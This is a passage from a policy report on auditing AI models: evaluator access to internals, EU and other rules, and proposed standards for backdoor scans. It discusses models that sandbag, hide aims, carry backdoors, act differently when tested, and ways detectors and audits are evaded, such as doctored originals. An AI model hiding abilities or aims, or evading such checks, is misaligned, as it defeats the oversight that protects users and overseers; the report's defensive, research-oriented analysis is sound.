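An interface that returns only scores can still leak activations if the evaluator chooses the probes. If the activations are (2, 1), a linear probe with weights (1, 0) returns 2, the first activation, and one with weights (0, 1) returns 1, the second. For a layer with 4,096 activations, 4,096 such probes would recover all of them. The developer could limit the number of probes, return only whether a score crosses a threshold, and review the pattern of requests. The controls Hurel and colleagues recommend include session logs and reviews of query patterns.

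Each restriction makes some kinds of inspection harder. A narrow interface suits an evaluator who wants to confirm a published result with a known probe. It suits exploratory work less well, because investigators often change their method when they see something odd, as they did in the sandbagging game. On-site access would make such changes easier but take more staff time.

Secure environments also have practical limits. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can work reliably at scale, and that some require all participants to be online at the same time. They still think existing safeguards are good enough for developers to offer AL2 now, but they treat AL3 as more experimental.

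### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Once it applies, Article 15 will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to make them suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks such as poisoned training data where appropriate. It does not require providers to examine weights or activations. A provider could use a backdoor scan as part of its evidence, or rely on access controls and outside testing.

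Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to protect them against cyberattacks. It doesn't mention internals either.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, when the Commission can request information, demand access to models or order a recall. Article 92 allows the Commission to seek access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Unlike most possible inspectors, the Commission does not have to rely on a voluntary agreement for access.

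Few companies face these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and warned that the threshold could soon include hundreds of models.

### What the EU code of practice requires

Providers can meet these obligations under the Act by following the code or in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that it is adequate.

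The code's clearest reference to internals is in Appendix 3.4, which says that the teams evaluating a model must have adequate access, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and the model's written reasoning. Appendix 3.5 says that qualified outside evaluators must receive "adequate access, information, time, and other resources" under the same terms. The code therefore permits white-box inspection, and developers should provide for it in suitable cases, but not every evaluation has to include evidence from internals.

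The qualifications for evaluators have a similar gap, because a team can meet them without any experience interpreting a model's internals. A relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' experience with the risk in question is enough. A qualified team might therefore receive activations and not know how to use them.

The code also bears on each of the four claims in different ways:

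- Backdoors: developers should reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering". This directs them to the data, not the finished weights.
- Hidden abilities: evaluations must use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of deception, such as sandbagging. The code suggests retraining and better prompts, among other methods, but not probes.
- Monitors: developers must test whether safeguards work under attack and how far people have got around them. They may use activation monitors or any other suitable kind.
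- The model in use: the code calls for attested hardware "as appropriate", but to prevent theft of unreleased weights, not to show customers which model is running.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A backdoored update could qualify for this exemption, because the backdoor wouldn't affect benchmark scores and the developer wouldn't know about it.

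After release, developers must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where available. That list does not include activations. Developers may provide access through an interface, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or, except in unusual cases, delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These protections make evaluators more independent, even where their access is shallow.

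The code's requirement that evaluations be at least "state of the art" is the wording most likely to make internal evidence compulsory. The code defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because outsiders had not used it on closed models. Apollo Research and AVERI can reply that developers had used it, and the definition isn't limited to what outsiders have done.

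The access evaluators need may depend on the claim being tested. The published evidence favours retraining for finding hidden abilities, and the code already names that method. The case for access to activations is stronger when testing whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, because its written reasoning by definition won't reveal this. Apollo Research suggests that the Commission settle which access is required in guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access.

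### Other laws and standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and applies to AI systems in general. The government published it to help create a global standard at ETSI, because AI has security risks that ordinary software lacks, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The resulting ETSI standard is EN 304 223. One provision of the UK code recommends that developers and operators monitor the internal states of their systems where they think this would help deal with security threats. An operator who decides that ordinary logs are enough can therefore still follow the code.

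ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments, and that it acts on them. The auditor doesn't have to inspect a model's weights. A certificate is useful evidence that the company would carry out a planned backdoor scan, but not that the scan works.

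NIST's cybersecurity profile and control overlays for AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, also focus on what organisations should achieve and which safeguards they should operate. A supplier that cites one of these documents to support a claim about its model should name the specific control and show the result of applying it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. It lets each developer decide how deep the assessors' access goes.

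| Rule | Force | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems; duties not yet in application | Silent |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law for models with systemic risk | Silent, but requires state-of-the-art evaluation |
| EU code, Appendix 3.4 | Voluntary | Permitted: activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" |
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary | Permitted for outside evaluators on the same terms |
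| UK AI cyber security code | Voluntary | Recommended where developers or operators think it would help |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certification | Silent |
| California SB 53 | Law for large developers of advanced models | Silent |

Government buyers could require more access than these rules do. Apollo Research proposes that the US government include deeper access in its standard evaluations when it buys advanced AI for high-stakes uses. A department could then refuse to buy a model unless its own evaluators could examine the model's activations, even if no law required the developer to show them to anyone else.

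## How could an assurance standard use evidence from inside a model?

Governments are starting to decide what an AI audit has to contain. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), he also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Researchers disagree about how much such a standard should rely on evidence from inside a model.

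### The case that outside tests cannot carry the claim

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. A model that hides an aim during tests would produce the same test record as a model with no such aim, so no amount of this testing can tell them apart. The paper accepts that behavioural tests are good enough for many narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

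Searching for a hidden aim from outside the model can also take millions of tests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models that secretly favour a particular party under certain conditions. An auditor would have to test every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible condition, using perhaps 20 simulated conversations for each. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 1,000 possible conditions, that is 20 million conversations. The study suggests that white-box methods may do better but did not test any.

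Seth and Sankarapu cite two results as evidence that inspecting a model's internals can help. In one, linear probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the other, an earlier auditing game on hidden objectives, teams with interpretability tools beat a team without them. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the losing team also lacked access to the training data.

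They then rated 21 laws, standards and policies on whether outside evaluators can routinely get the access needed to produce the evidence each one accepts. Sixteen were amber, meaning evaluators lack the access but secure arrangements could supply it. Three were red, meaning evaluators do not have the necessary access at scale. The text gives the number of reds as four, but it counts California's vetoed SB 1047 twice. Singapore's AI Verify was partly green because it mostly tests properties that evaluators can measure from outside. A UN resolution had no rating.

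This audit is a rough guide at best. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and the ratings depend on how they interpret each law. California's SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act amber, although both accept outside tests and documents as evidence. SB 53 requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to establish the absence of hidden objectives. A legislator could reply that the law requires disclosure, not proof, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that part of the gap may be deliberate for this reason.

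### A pilot for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to separate claims that outside tests can support from claims that they can't. They also propose a voluntary pilot that would add internal evidence to the testing that evaluators already do before a model's release. In their example, a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons. The developer would supply three results:

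- A linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt will lead to a refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on new examples.
- An activation-patching experiment, which replaces activations at one place in the model with those from another input. It should identify components whose removal lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the components emerged during that training.

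An independent body would set these minimums, so a developer and its evaluator could agree to make them stricter but not looser. The evaluator would reproduce the results on secure hardware within a fixed budget, such as one day on a single high-end GPU, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for full patching on models with 405 billion or more.

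The pilot doesn't test claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden aim, although those claims motivated it. Evaluators can check refusals by prompting the model, and the rules exclude any claim they can't score on held-out examples. They have no such examples for the claim "This model has no hidden aim" unless somebody plants an aim. A successful pilot would usefully show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it wouldn't show how to support claims of absence. The AUC threshold is also a poor choice, because a monitor can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at the low false-alarm rate a live service needs. Requiring a minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate would avoid this problem.

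### The case for authorising uses instead

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that explaining a model's internals should not decide whether anyone may use it. (An anonymous conference submission, also called *The Open-Box Fallacy*, has the same abstract, components and tables, so it is the same paper and adds no independent support.)

Konrad and colleagues' main analogy is with surgeons. Institutions let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition, but they examine her competence, monitor her results, hold her liable for malpractice and can withdraw her authority. Konrad and colleagues would treat AI similarly and authorise a specific use rather than a model in general, because a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In one field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely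 to solve a complex managerial problem correctly.

They propose a standard called Verification Coverage, with six components.

| Component | Question | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the authorised use? | Share of queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and data on how well evaluators keep up with more capable models |
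| Monitoring maturity | Would the operator notice failures after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | An appeal route with measured response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | What would lead the operator to restrict or withdraw the system? | Set thresholds, a named decision-maker and a measured time to act |

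Each component v scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The minimum-composition rule then takes the lowest score:

VC_min = min(v₁, v₂, ..., v₆)

A system with five of the six components has an average of 0.83 but a minimum of 0, so it does not get authorisation. A system with all six has a minimum of 1, which only makes it eligible for consideration.

The rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues rated how well existing rules in five sectors, including medicine and credit, provide the six components, and at least one component was rated "low" in every sector. In medicine, the low rating was for monitoring, because only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US regulator had a prospective study of their performance after release. If "low" counts as 0, an operator who did only what the existing rules provide for would fail in all five sectors.

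Verification Coverage is much weaker against backdoors, because a backdoored model can work well until somebody uses the trigger. Every copy of the model is then vulnerable. The fictional Assistant 4.2 could score 1 on all six components and still have a backdoor in its weights.

Konrad and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But they add that understanding a model does not mean controlling it. They cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards from a model's activations much better than its outputs reflected them, with a gap of 53 points. That result counts against relying on internal methods to correct a model, but it supports using them for detection.

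### How far the two positions conflict

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that neither outside tests nor internal evidence is enough by itself, and Seth and Sankarapu do not want to make internal evidence compulsory yet. Seth and Sankarapu assess a property of a model and Konrad and colleagues authorise a use, but whether to authorise a use can depend on a property. For example, a bank that wants Assistant 4.2 to write its login code has good reason to demand evidence about backdoors, while a school that uses it to suggest essay titles has much less.

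They do conflict when an important use depends on a claim that nobody can verify. Seth and Sankarapu would narrow the claims that regulators ask developers to support. Konrad and colleagues would let the system advise a named person who makes the decisions, but not act on its own. Their approach is more cautious, but it helps only if that person can spot the problem, and a programmer reviewing Assistant 4.2's login code might also miss a subtle flaw.

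A standard can use internal evidence before anyone fully understands a model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes full understanding of agents on long tasks as far beyond current methods, but describes studying particular mechanisms, such as those involved in following harmful instructions, as feasible in the near term. This favours requirements that are each tied to a single security claim.

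### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, cover only the access, information and time that evaluators get. An AAL also reflects the auditors' methods, their independence and how much of the company they examine.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
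|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries, written reasoning and logits; filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections |
| Methods | Private tests and limited simulated attacks | Repeats of the company's own tests; a search for sandbagging using internals | Continuous monitoring; interpretability research on the models | Hardware attestation; several independent teams |
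| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with new cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's ability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on retraining, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Stated blind spots | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion; tampered hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
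| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal recommends at least AAL-1 for all of the most capable systems and calls for the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes the cost estimates as very uncertain.

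A model's internals first matter at AAL-2, where auditors can use them to investigate sandbagging. At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access and carry out "comprehensive interpretability research". But none of the four example conclusions depends on reading a model's activations, and most of the blind spots concern companies that mislead their auditors. A model can have a backdoor or hidden abilities that its developer doesn't know about, so even an honest company could pass an audit with a compromised model.

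*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the broadest audit scope in the literature. But the scale includes no requirement for how well the auditors' interpretability methods must work. In the sandbagging game, specialists initially cleared Cedar even though they had full access to the weights.

### Four ways to write a requirement

Suppose a supplier has a backdoor scanner that is worthless because it flags 5% of backdoored models and the same share of clean ones. Standards could treat this scanner very differently, depending on what they require.

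A standard could require access for evaluators but let them choose the method. *Comprehension Audits* describes a voluntary standard of this kind, which sets conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can see the AI systems, data and documents, but the standard does not require access to the development process, the software code or the staff. Leaving the method open lets evaluators adopt new tools at once, but it also lets them use the worthless scanner, because the access requirement does not cover detection.

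A standard could instead require the supplier to disclose the scanner's error rates on planted flaws. The supplier would then have to publish the two figures of 5%, and an informed buyer would see that a clean scan means nothing. But error rates can mislead if the test models are too similar. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector whose published false-alarm rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe. When the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of the steps in training) to a quarter of its original value, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run, but six clean models are too few for a firm conclusion. A disclosure rule should therefore also cover how the test models were made and how many there were.

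The third option is to test the laboratories. A standards body would send each laboratory a mixture of clean and backdoored models without saying which were which, and accredit only those that found enough of the backdoors. A laboratory using the worthless scanner would soon fail. Existing accreditation doesn't work this way. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* describes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify how companies manage AI. The standard does not cover inspecting the AI systems themselves.

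Keeping such a test blind takes care. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to look for planted flaws in medical models. The researchers added each flaw inside the tool that Astra used to query the model, so the tool's output could have revealed it. To prevent this, they removed file paths and internal code from error messages and checked beforehand that all 32 models, flawed and clean, answered in the same form.

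Blind tests are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answers is no longer blind. Taylor and colleagues had one investigating team and ten test models, and say they could not estimate detection rates from their study. A standards body would need a steady supply of new test models and several laboratories.

Finally, a standard could grade claims by the depth of inspection, as Common Criteria does for other IT products. Grades are easy to compare, but if they measured only access and effort, the worthless scanner could earn the highest grade. A minimum rule like the one in Verification Coverage would prevent this if it covered detection performance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a similar rule, in which the weakest stage of a system's life cycle sets its overall rating. It also has a separate rating for "inadequate access", so buyers can tell a system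 that did badly from one that nobody could examine properly.

### A specimen requirement

These designs work better together. Access makes inspection possible, disclosed error rates show how reliable a result is, blind trials make those rates more credible, and a grade summarises them. The table applies all four to the claim that a model contains no planted backdoor of a stated type. It is an illustration with example numbers, not a proposal from any standards body.

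At every depth, the supplier would also have to state the model's hash, the type of trigger and behaviour, the assumed attacker and an expiry date.

| | Depth 1: records | Depth 2: supplier's scan | Depth 3: independent scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | Signed records of the data, the training runs and who could change the weights | As for depth 1 | Also random numbers for training from a source outside the supplier's control |
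| Inspection | None | The supplier scans the weights with a named tool and logs every scan | An accredited laboratory runs the scans and keeps the log |
| Trials of the scanner | None | The supplier plants backdoors in copies of its model and publishes all hits, misses and false alarms | Three outside teams plant 50 backdoors each, and one team knows the scanner. Working blind, the laboratory catches at least 45 from each team and flags at most 5 of 50 clean copies |
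| Link to the model in use | The operator confirms the hash | The operator confirms the hash | The servers attest to the hash |
| Permitted statement | "We controlled who could change this model. Nobody has scanned its weights for backdoors." | "Our scan found no backdoor of this type. In our own trials, the scanner caught 40 of 50." | "An independent scan found no backdoor of this type. In blind trials, the laboratory caught at least 45 of 50 from each team." |

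The weakest row would set the grade. A supplier with an independent scan and blind trials but no attestation could claim only depth 2.

Depth 2 has no pass mark, so a supplier can meet it with a mediocre scanner by publishing the figures. Microsoft's scanner, which found five of six insecure-code backdoors, would be acceptable at depth 2, but six trials are far too few for depth 3.

The supplier would have to train the clean copies with several recipes, because a change in learning rate can cause false alarms. Even at depth 3, the claim would cover only the stated type of backdoor.

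### Objections

One objection is that a standard would be out of date before laboratories learned to apply it. The journalist Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The specimen names no tool, so a laboratory could switch to a better scanner as soon as it passed the trials. But attackers invent new kinds of trigger, so the standards body would have to renew the planted backdoors used in the trials regularly. Advice on methods could go in a separate document. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for researchers to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing, which would suit such a document better than a revision every five years.

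Developers will also optimise for whatever the standard tests. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train its model to contain a neat representation for a probe to find, even if that representation had no real effect on the model's behaviour in use. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one. In their pilot, the evaluator controls the held-out examples and an independent body sets the minimums. But the developer still supplies all three results and the code that the evaluator reruns, so a dishonest developer could shape much of the evidence. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) found that an adversary could also defeat a comparison between a model and its original by supplying a doctored original, or by training the model against the detector.

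The best reply is to take these choices away from the developer. The laboratory would pick the tests, keep the planted backdoors secret and get the original's hash from its publisher. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments in which the company cannot watch the tests. Secrecy gives little protection if the developer can obtain the same scanner, so one of the planting teams at depth 3 knows how the scanner works.

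Inspection could also turn into a checklist, a danger that *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its most urgent concerns. A laboratory can't find 45 of 50 hidden backdoors just by filling in a form, because it has to look hard at the model. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, with the power to revoke accreditation. This would not solve every problem with badly designed audits, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A laboratory could be excellent at finding backdoors but unable to assess those harms.

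A certificate may also make buyers too confident. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings of the test. The same difficulty applies to tests with planted backdoors. To limit overconfidence, the specimen prescribes the supplier's wording so that the statement includes the trial results, and it gives every claim an expiry date. A standard could also forbid suppliers to advertise the depth without the full statement, but some buyers will still look only at the grade.

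The last objection is cost. At the estimated prices, an AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue 15–30% of that revenue. However, most small companies adapt somebody else's model and could rely on the original developer's evidence for the weights they have not changed. They would still need to scan their own version, but they could compare it with the original rather than start from nothing. Konrad and colleagues' approach suggests that the required depth could also depend on the use, so a company offering essay titles would need only depth 1.

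Small developers could also share the expense. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. A similar association for AI could pay for test models that all its members use. It could also reduce laboratories' dependence on any single client, which is Koivula and Tlaie's main worry about the present arrangements. Even with shared funding, finding enough qualified auditors could be difficult. Fortune (2026) identified this as one of the challenges in its report on the launch of AVERI.
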